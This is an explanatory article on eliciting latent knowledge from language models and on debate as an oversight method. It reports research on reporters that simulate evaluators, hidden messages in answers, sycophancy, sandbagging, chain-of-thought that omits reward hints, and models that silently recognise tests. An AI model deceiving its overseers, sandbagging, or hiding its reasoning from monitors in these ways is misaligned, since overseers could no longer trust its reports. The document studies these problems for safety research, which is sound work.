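# Debate as a way of getting language models to report what they know

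## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Debate is a method of questioning AI systems in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Researchers study it because a language model can hold information that its answers leave out or contradict, and its trainers often cannot tell when this happens. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center named the underlying problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses but that its questioners cannot see, and ELK is the problem of training the model to report it honestly.

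*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so its owners hand the controls to an AI. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage people would like.

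When the footage looks good to people, the diamond is usually safe. But a search through complicated plans can also find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, and people approve that plan because the footage looks fine.

The predictor has still forecast the picture correctly, and it could hardly do that without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations. If it ignored the tampering, it would forecast an ordinary view of the room, perhaps with an empty pedestal. So the system already contains the information the owners need. Installing more cameras might work for a time, but Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system what happened than depend on cameras, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat the new ones too, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against their own security system is in a dangerous position.

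The owners add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. But two very different reporters would answer every question in those cases correctly.

The direct translator puts the predictor's own understanding into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and gives the matching human description, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. When tampering fools the people watching, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator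 answers that it is there. Training on human judgments may produce either, because the two give the same answers in the easy cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the term evaluation simulator instead of human simulator, since whatever scores the answers need not be a person.

Friedl and colleagues also clarify the word "latent", which the 2021 report left ambiguous. They call a fact latent if the party asking the question cannot observe it directly, whether the model observes it or only infers it. In their example, a drone streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator. Both the operator and the drone's AI receive the same data, but only the AI can interpret the scanner's cloud of points and use it to judge the shape and distance of objects. Researchers testing debate call this kind of advantage an ability gap,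 and distinguish it from an information gap, where the debaters can see material that the judge cannot.

### When a model "knows better"

A wrong answer may be a plain mistake. To show that a training method has failed at ELK, Christiano and colleagues require a case in which the model gives a bad answer despite knowing better, and they break this into three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough, for example, that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
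- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Normally this means that the question concerns something concrete that people easily understand, and that the situation is a central example and not a borderline one.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

The vault example meets all of these conditions. Suppose the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the plan puts a convincing fake on the pedestal, and the system can handle ordinary sentences about diamonds and rooms. If the system then answers "yes, the diamond is still there", it fails to report something it knows.

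Real language models are harder to judge, mainly because it is hard to tell whether they meet the condition about knowledge. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. The bad behaviour would look the same whether such a model was deceiving people strategically or acting on something like a conditioned reflex, with no contrary belief behind it.

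Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. They do not expect a good reporter to settle, for example, whether something an AI assembled atom by atom counts as a strawberry. This limit makes failures easier to identify, because nobody can excuse a wrong answer about the diamond by disputing what "diamond" means. They also think that narrow answers may be enough for safety. If it has become debatable whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone badly wrong. And if AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can take up the harder questions later.

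The boundary depends on how the questioner understands the world. Suppose Bob picks a number at random and says "7", but tiny machines in his brain influenced his choice. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people have no fuller account of how anyone picks a random number. Now suppose the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and they make him say that the capital of France is Paris. People would ordinarily explain this answer by saying that Bob learned the fact and remembers it, and a reporter that gave this explanation would be unambiguously wrong.

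Narrow elicitation does not cover subtle manipulation, such as an advertisement chosen to shift someone's values slowly in a way they would never notice. Christiano and colleagues hope to deal with such manipulation by separate means that they have not worked out. Narrow elicitation also still faces the difficulty they consider central, ontology mismatch, in which a model represents the world in concepts that do not line up with human ones. The question about the diamond may be clear to the owner even though nothing in the predictor corresponds neatly to "diamond".

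### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model believes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on his linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, but on this occasion they wrongly report offside, so the referee's decision to give offside is honest but untrue.

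A second referee mistakenly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he disregards them and disallows it. He too is honest but wrong, though he had all the information he needed and was misled by his false belief about the linesmen. If he had repeated their report only to please his superiors, while still believing it false, his call would have been truthful but dishonest.

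The formal version is short. Let *Y* be the fact in question and let Pr stand for the probabilities that the agent itself assigns, given what it has observed. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | observations) for every possible value *y′*.

Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess. If there are only two possible answers and an agent considers "offside" 51% likely, it is honest when it says "offside", even though it is nearly undecided. Friedl and colleagues note that someone might instead want to know how confident the agent is, which would need a different definition.

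To check whether an answer is truthful, a supervisor needs access to the facts, which they lack when the fact is latent. Checking whether the answer is honest requires access to the model's beliefs, which developers do not normally have either. A human simulator makes the problem worse because its answers differ from the model's beliefs only where people are mistaken.

### Whether a language model has beliefs at all

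The definition of honesty presupposes that a model believes something. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge, and work with informal signs of it. The most useful sign is that some feature of the model's internal computation varies reliably with the fact in question, and that this connection helps the model do better at its training task. In the vault example, the feature that tracks the tampering also makes the forecast accurate. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge always requires these signs, or that they could test for them in any given model.

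Some writers doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models. Emily Bender and her co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together word sequences with no reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow which. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

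Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that these arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text may do it better by keeping track of what is true. They claim only that this shows belief is possible. They regard whether a model has beliefs as a largely empirical question, because in some settings there is little pressure to have accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. In the later journal version, they add that if a model's tracking of truth guides what it does, it makes sense to call that tracking belief.

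That connection to action matters because information alone is not enough for belief. A state can represent the world without being a belief, since beliefs have their own standards of correctness. *Are language models rational?* (2024) starts from an easy argument that overlooks this distinction, namely that a model which correctly names the capital of France knows the answer and therefore believes it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for an internal representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet them to different degrees, which seems more workable than requiring a yes or no.

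A model's beliefs are hard to measure, even if we accept that it has them. When asked what it believes, a model can give the kind of answer that training favoured without inspecting its internal state. An alternative is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements, using Meta's LLaMA 30b. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. They had probably learned to detect something other than truth.

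More recent work gives firmer support to the idea that language models have beliefs, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, but weaker models did much worse. This is substantial evidence that highly capable models have beliefs, on the view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough.

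Consistent answers are weaker evidence about latent knowledge. A model that consistently gave the answers a human would expect could also pass such a test, and the single number would then describe the human's expected opinion. A model that is consistent across one set of prompts may also change its answers under pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) found lines of conversation that led every model it describes to reverse or suspend basic commitments, although some newer models held out longer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors and concluded that current ones cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

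Researchers can work on ELK without a full theory of belief. In cases like the vault, a model uses the relevant fact to do its job and then gives an answer that contradicts it, so they can call that a failure to report. Christiano and colleagues expect the field to have made significant progress by the time the failures are subtle enough for people to argue over whether the model "really knew".

### Debate and related methods

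Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. Two debaters argue before a judge, a human or weaker model that decides the outcome. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to point out what its opponent conceals. To measure how much an opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. An opponent may add little against an obfuscated argument, which is known to contain an error that neither debater can feasibly find.

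"Multi-agent debate" commonly refers to a different, cooperative procedure in which several models exchange and revise their answers to reach a more accurate one. It does not have two advocates argue against each other before a less capable judge, so an improvement in accuracy from it is not evidence that debate of that kind would expose a model that was withholding what it knew.

Christiano and colleagues considered debate as a way for AI to help people understand more of the world. They concluded that, even if debate worked as intended, it would not solve ELK in the worst case, because the predictor might have learned things that people could not come to understand with a comparable amount of computation.

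## Why training on human judgments does not guarantee honest answers

The most direct way to train a reporter is to reward it for matching people's answers in easy cases, and hope it still answers correctly about plans too complicated for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues use this as their baseline strategy.

There is some reason for this hope, because the predictor has already computed what happens in the room, and putting that result into words may be the easiest way to answer a question about it. To see how the strategy could still fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human evaluators each reason with a Bayes net, a network whose arrows show which variables depend on which others.

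The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's variables into values for the person's variables. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and feeds them into the person's network. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps to reduce its error on the labelled cases. If people judge all of those cases correctly, both reporters have equally low error.

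### A worked example

Suppose evaluators label 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the reporter earns a point each time it matches the label. In 20 cases, a reflection makes an empty pedestal look occupied, so the evaluators answer that the diamond is there. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores 1,000. The direct translator gives the true answer every time and scores 980. Training on these labels favours the dishonest reporter, and collecting more labels of the same kind would increase its lead.

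This happens because the errors follow a pattern. If the evaluators had instead pressed the wrong button 20 times at random, the simulator could not predict which cases they would get wrong. It would do best by always giving the true answer, and so would score the same as the direct translator.

| Evaluators' errors in 1,000 cases | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| 20, in a predictable pattern | 1,000 | 980 |
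| 20, at random | 980 | 980 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Christiano and colleagues see several ways to deal with errors. Trainers could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out how the evaluators might be mistaken, so that they drop the doubtful cases. Trainers could also find and recheck the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, it can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues worry more about the tie in the bottom row, because there is no faulty label to find.

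One way to break the tie is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted operator could run the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then record what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. Training on the operator's labels then penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer, but not the direct translator.

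*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar principle to training a language model to speak through an honest second persona. An external model that helps produce the training data receives a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and is told which set produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response would lack this information, so the persona cannot reproduce the data just by simulating such a reviewer.

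Better-informed labels rule out some bad reporters, but not one that Christiano and colleagues describe. This reporter checks for all 100 flaws and reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts, so its answers match the operator's labels. But it would miss an attack that exploited an effect in the camera's transistors that no person understands. The same objection applies to labels that people produce with help from AI, including through debate.

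### The problem as a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues turned this informal argument into theorems. They represent training with a causal influence diagram, a chart of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Circles stand for chance events, squares for an agent's decisions, and diamonds for the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a square means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

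In the paper's main example, a weather AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the AI may be able to infer whether the sun was out. The developers can reward a correct answer about rainfall, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so they cannot make the reward depend directly on whether the sun was out.

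The framework also covers changes in circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, the AI learns of this, and the developers score its answers against another weather station. The AI should then stop reporting "no wind" and estimate the wind from its other measurements. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if, after every such change, it adopts the policy with the highest expected score.

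They define honesty with two diagrams, one of how the world works and one of how the agent believes it works. The second diagram supplies the probabilities for the best-guess definition given earlier, and an agent counts as honest only if all its answers meet that definition in all circumstances. A training strategy solves ELK if it produces an agent that is honest and robustly capable.

### When rewarding truth is enough

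Since developers cannot normally see an agent's beliefs, they might reward true answers instead. Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions under which truthful and honest policies are the same. First, the agent's observations must settle the question, meaning that the true diagram assigns one answer a probability of 1 given those observations. Second, the agent must be capable enough to use what it observes.

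The proof relies on earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's co-authors, which connects an agent's performance with the accuracy of its picture of the world. Let *δ* be a limit on the agent's regret, the expected score it gives up compared with the best possible policy. For small *δ*, the agent's probabilities differ from the true ones by at most *C* × *δ*, where *C* is a constant. The true probability of the right answer *y\** is 1, so

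Pr(*Y* = *y\** | observations) ≥ 1 − *Cδ*,

where Pr again stands for the agent's own probabilities. Once *Cδ* is below one half, the agent considers the right answer more likely than all the others combined, and its honest answer is true.

In the earlier football examples, the referee with fallible linesmen fails the first condition and the referee who imagined bribery fails the second.

Rewarding truth can encourage honesty even when these conditions fail. If a referee is paid for every call that an infallible video review confirms, he does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be correct. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have no such infallible check, and their next two theorems deal with evaluators who can be wrong.

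### Imperfect and perfect feedback

In Theorem 5.1, the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 if it does not. The evaluator makes "learnable mistakes" if, in some training situation, the agent's observations make one answer most likely to be true and a different answer most likely to be the evaluator's verdict. In that situation, every robustly capable agent gives the answer it expects from the evaluator, because that answer is more likely to score 1. Such an agent also has an accurate picture of the world, so it does not believe this answer. In the worked example, the 20 reflections are learnable mistakes.

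The theorem applies to agents that collect every available point, and real training often falls short of that. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors but copied others. One explanation for the avoided errors is that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and the truth may be simpler than the truth plus a collection of mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect training to preserve errors that follow a simple rule and account for many labels, such as agreeing with the user.

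Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. All the labels are right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in harder programs. The proof compares a scoring rule that rewards the true answer with one that rewards the engineer's answer. During training, the same policies are best under both rules. An agent that always gives the engineer's answer therefore looks perfect in training but repeats the engineer's mistakes on the harder programs.

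The conclusion is that a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator if the strategy is "indifferent between robustly capable agents". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion depends largely on this premise. The simulator is one of the agents with a perfect training score, so a strategy that may produce any such agent may produce the simulator.

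The theorem gives no probability for this outcome. Training might produce the honest agent 99 times in 100, or never. The theorem also doesn't apply if the developers have good grounds for believing that their method favours honest agents over simulators. Friedl and colleagues state the result more broadly in their abstract, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the formal theorem also requires the premise of indifference. In practice, the theorem shows that a proposed solution must provide a reason to expect the honest agent beyond good answers in training.

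The theorems also rest on several other assumptions:

- The agent's diagram contains the same variables as the true one, and each question clearly refers to one of them. This sets aside ontology mismatch. Without it, even the definition of an honest answer becomes uncertain, because the agent may have no variable that corresponds to the question.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
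- The evaluator has a correct model of the world and goes wrong only through lack of information. Friedl and colleagues themselves call this too optimistic.
- For Theorems 4.1 and 5.1, the agent's answer affects nothing but its score, and the best policy depends on the circumstances. The results then hold for almost all diagrams. A reporter whose answer leads the vault's owners to change their plan would fall outside this setting.

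Economists have designed ways to make people reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each person does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain that this does not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the auction works only if the winner receives the item. A language model in use typically gains or loses nothing from a particular answer, so its training must produce honesty that persists without a reward.

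### Penalties that favour the direct translator

If two reporters score the same on the training data, a regulariser could decide between them by adding a small penalty for some feature of a model other than its wrong answers, such as its size. Christiano and colleagues considered several regularisers and looked for a situation in which each would favour the human simulator. They reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples do not show that the method would usually fail.

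Penalizing complexity may not reliably favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The translator could be simpler because it needs only a way to express each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator may grow as the predictor grows, whereas the simulator's size depends only on the human model. For example, if the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator asked how many people are in a room must get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and eventually to people. With enough of these layers, simulating a person becomes simpler than translating.

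Penalising computation time gives the translator a better chance because it can reuse the predictor's work, whereas the simulator must reason through the human model to answer even one question. But translation might be slow for a predictor with 10 trillion variables, and the training questions might be easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly. Harder questions do not necessarily help, since both reporters could fail on one about an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a set of questions that would keep the translator faster, and they considered this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

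A related idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor's final output. The predictor may work out that a thief has taken the diamond long before it works out what the camera will show. An honest reporter could answer at that point, while the simulator would have to wait for the predicted footage. But a careful thief might disable the camera first and decide whether to steal the diamond later. The predictor would then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond was stolen, so the simulator could answer sooner than the honest reporter.

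Trainers could also compare answers across cases. Suppose two plans are nearly identical, but tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only where people could see it, that suggests it is a human simulator. But a more elaborate bad reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent, and this might still take less work than translating a very large predictor. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case.

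### Counterexamples from the ELK prize

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, the centre received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Each prize-winning proposal overcame the counterexamples the centre had listed so far, and the judges then looked for new ones.

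One group of proposals started from two worlds that look the same on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different ones. Trainers might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

But a bad reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that a program uses to make random choices. It uses the seed to pick one of the situations a person would think possible given the footage, then describes that situation. Its answers vary with the predictor's state and sound plausible to people, but they do not reflect what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, then simulating a person and adding this random choice is still simpler than translating.

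Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers should then earn less reward. But the reporter could still hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. The Alignment Research Center imagined a reporter that encodes messages in its claims about the dark side of the moon. Removing irrelevant questions would stop that trick, but when tampering is possible, people also cannot settle many relevant questions from the footage.

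Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. In his example, a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, more quickly on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching can notice. The human simulator then switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe, although the event is almost the same as on the ninth attempt. Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and comparing the predictor's internal states may not provide one, because similar states can represent very different worlds. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning.

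Some entrants suggested training a sequence of reporters alongside increasingly powerful predictors. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because each later adjustment is small. The centre's counterexample is a predictor that gradually starts to use a new way of modelling the world. But the honest reporter needs a whole new translation as soon as the new method contributes at all. Adding a human simulator for that part could be easier than learning that translation, and the resulting reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

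These counterexamples generally depend on human simulation being simpler or faster than direct translation, and some also make assumptions about what a bad reporter could compute. Whether those conditions hold for a particular language model is an empirical question. Still, the counterexamples show that a dishonest reporter, as well as an honest one, can give variable, useful or consistent answers.

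### Three reasons a language model may not say what it knows

The vault's reporter has one job and one kind of training, but a chatbot usually goes through several kinds of training, each of which can lead it to leave out something it knows.

A language model first learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If an article begins with a popular misconception, the most likely continuation may repeat it, even if the model has learned the correct fact from other sources. This error comes from imitation, not from an incentive to conceal the fact or from raters rewarding the wrong answer. A prompt that reads like the opening of an expert's textbook may be enough to get a different answer. Christiano and colleagues warned that, as models became harder to understand, it would become less clear whether they were explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say.

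After a model learns to predict text, developers commonly train it further on people's judgments of its answers. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn sycophancy, which *AI Deception* (2025) describes as putting a user's approval ahead of accuracy. This is a learnable mistake of the kind in Theorem 5.1. Better ratings would remove the reward for sycophancy, but the tie between honesty and simulation would remain.

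Harris and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy without correcting the ratings. Their model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Training gave it points for agreeing even when the user was wrong, and each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, which the model had not seen in training. Averaged over nine runs, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. It learned to follow the description in six of the runs but remained sycophantic in the other three.

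The Alignment Research Center had discussed a similar idea in the prize results, which was to label each judgment with its evaluator's quality and then ask the model how a better evaluator than any in the data would answer. It objected that the model could learn how the existing judgments arose and behave badly when given a label that the process could never have produced. The addition experiment is a weak test of this objection. Wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points in training, and correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1, so honesty already earned more points in the lower half of that range. The model did not have to extrapolate far, and the researchers knew every correct answer.

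A model may also conceal something because doing so serves a goal. *AI Deception* calls it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms during evaluation or training, often to escape detection or regulation. The paper also counts sycophancy as deception, but a model can learn to agree with people without planning to mislead them. Better ratings may not stop deliberate withholding, because the model can answer correctly whenever it expects someone to check. Christiano and colleagues think the search for regularisers could help here too, since developers again need to favour an honest model over a dishonest one with the same training score.

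Asking a model whether it is sandbagging does not reliably reveal why it performs poorly. Cooney asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from Meta, falsely confessed on three, including by claiming that its training had taught it to underperform on certain evaluations. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B falsely confessed on six, while three other ordinary models correctly denied everything. A confession is therefore weak evidence unless investigators know how often that model confesses falsely.

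## Evidence that language models know things they do not say

A wrong or incomplete answer is weak evidence that a model is withholding information, because the model may never have had it. Researchers therefore look for other evidence of what the model knows. They examine its activations, study how its behaviour changes, or plant the knowledge themselves. Evidence from activations is not enough on its own, because some information in a model seems to have no effect on what the model does.

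### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models store more facts than they express. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than every external score.

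Gekhman and colleagues computed the internal score with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer, so the probe could not have memorised the facts in the test.

The test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's candidate answers scored as follows:

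| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

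The probe ranks both correct answers highest, while the model itself would usually output "BMW". But the probe scores "Volvo Buses" below one half, so it would classify that answer as wrong, with low confidence, if given it alone.

The probe beat every external score for all three models on all four topics. The average relative gap was 40%. For example, if the best external score ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a probe with that advantage would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was fairly good at checking answers it was given. This difference matters for debate, where an opponent can propose the answer that a model failed to produce.

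For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had been added to the sampled answers.

This is better evidence of knowledge than a probe's ability to sort single statements into true and false, since a model can doubt a wrong answer without knowing the right one. But it shows only that the model has the information. Gemma presumably didn't use it when answering, or it would not have said "BMW", and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was concealing anything. Part of the gap may also arise because the probe learned from labelled examples and the external scores did not. Gekhman and colleagues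 tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because of the cost, and the gap differed so much between Gemma and Llama that it is risky to guess its size for a bigger model.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text fully described how they reached the answer, a supervisor could read it to find what the answer left out.

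In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they use to answer questions. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. In another, Anthropic told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the correct answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information. After checking that the hints had helped the models reach their answers, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

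Here the information clearly affects behaviour, which the evidence about buses and record labels did not show. It is still unclear whether the model represents the fact that the hint affected its answer. The hint could sway the answer the way a shop's background music sways a customer who doesn't notice it, in which case the model would have no knowledge of the hint's effect to report.

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that on logic puzzles DeepSeek R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. Inattention alone would not easily produce this difference. R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less often when the hint was helpful, so helpful hints were changing how it worked even though its written reasoning rarely mentioned them. This counts against the explanation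 that R1 had no reliance to report because it would have solved the puzzles anyway.

Omissions also occur when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary yes-or-no questions and treats it as a warning sign when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, supporting each with a different line of reasoning. Models trained to reason at length did this less than others, but still did it. A model's reasoning can also appear faithful but omit key factors, which makes the model hard to monitor, according to earlier work described in *Lie to Me* (2026).

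The 2025 percentages are for models that developers have since replaced. Updating the percentages is difficult because several developers now show users only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has since tried to read the unspoken part directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an unchanged copy of the model and record an activation from it. A second copy, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a text description. A third, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to recover the activation. If *h* is the original and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

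‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between them. A description that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse.

This formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled, but the reconstructor could still decode it. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The descriptions then stayed readable, and the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

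The team used the method to look for unspoken recognition of tests in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 random points from the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description at any of these points expressed awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that this happened on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, although the model never voiced suspicion there, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

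Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured a model's awareness of being evaluated across 16 evaluations. They found awareness above 5% on ten, and on seven of those the model's visible text showed none. The method also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions used for comparison, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

No one can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect whether it believed it was being tested. When they pushed its activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, measured awareness rose, and when they pushed them away, it fell. When they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of these differences were small enough to be noise.

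These checks support comparisons between situations, but 26% is not the model's probability of being in a test. The rule of counting a transcript because of one description in 50 is arbitrary, and it can also miss awareness that is there. On a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude had openly written down, apparently because few of the 50 random points fell near the passage where Claude wrote about it.

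A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the information in the descriptions. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the researchers edited them to state that even numbers earned a penalty. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at one point in the prompt. Odd answers became more common, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit did not specify which number to produce, so it seems to have changed a belief about the reward that guided the model's choice.

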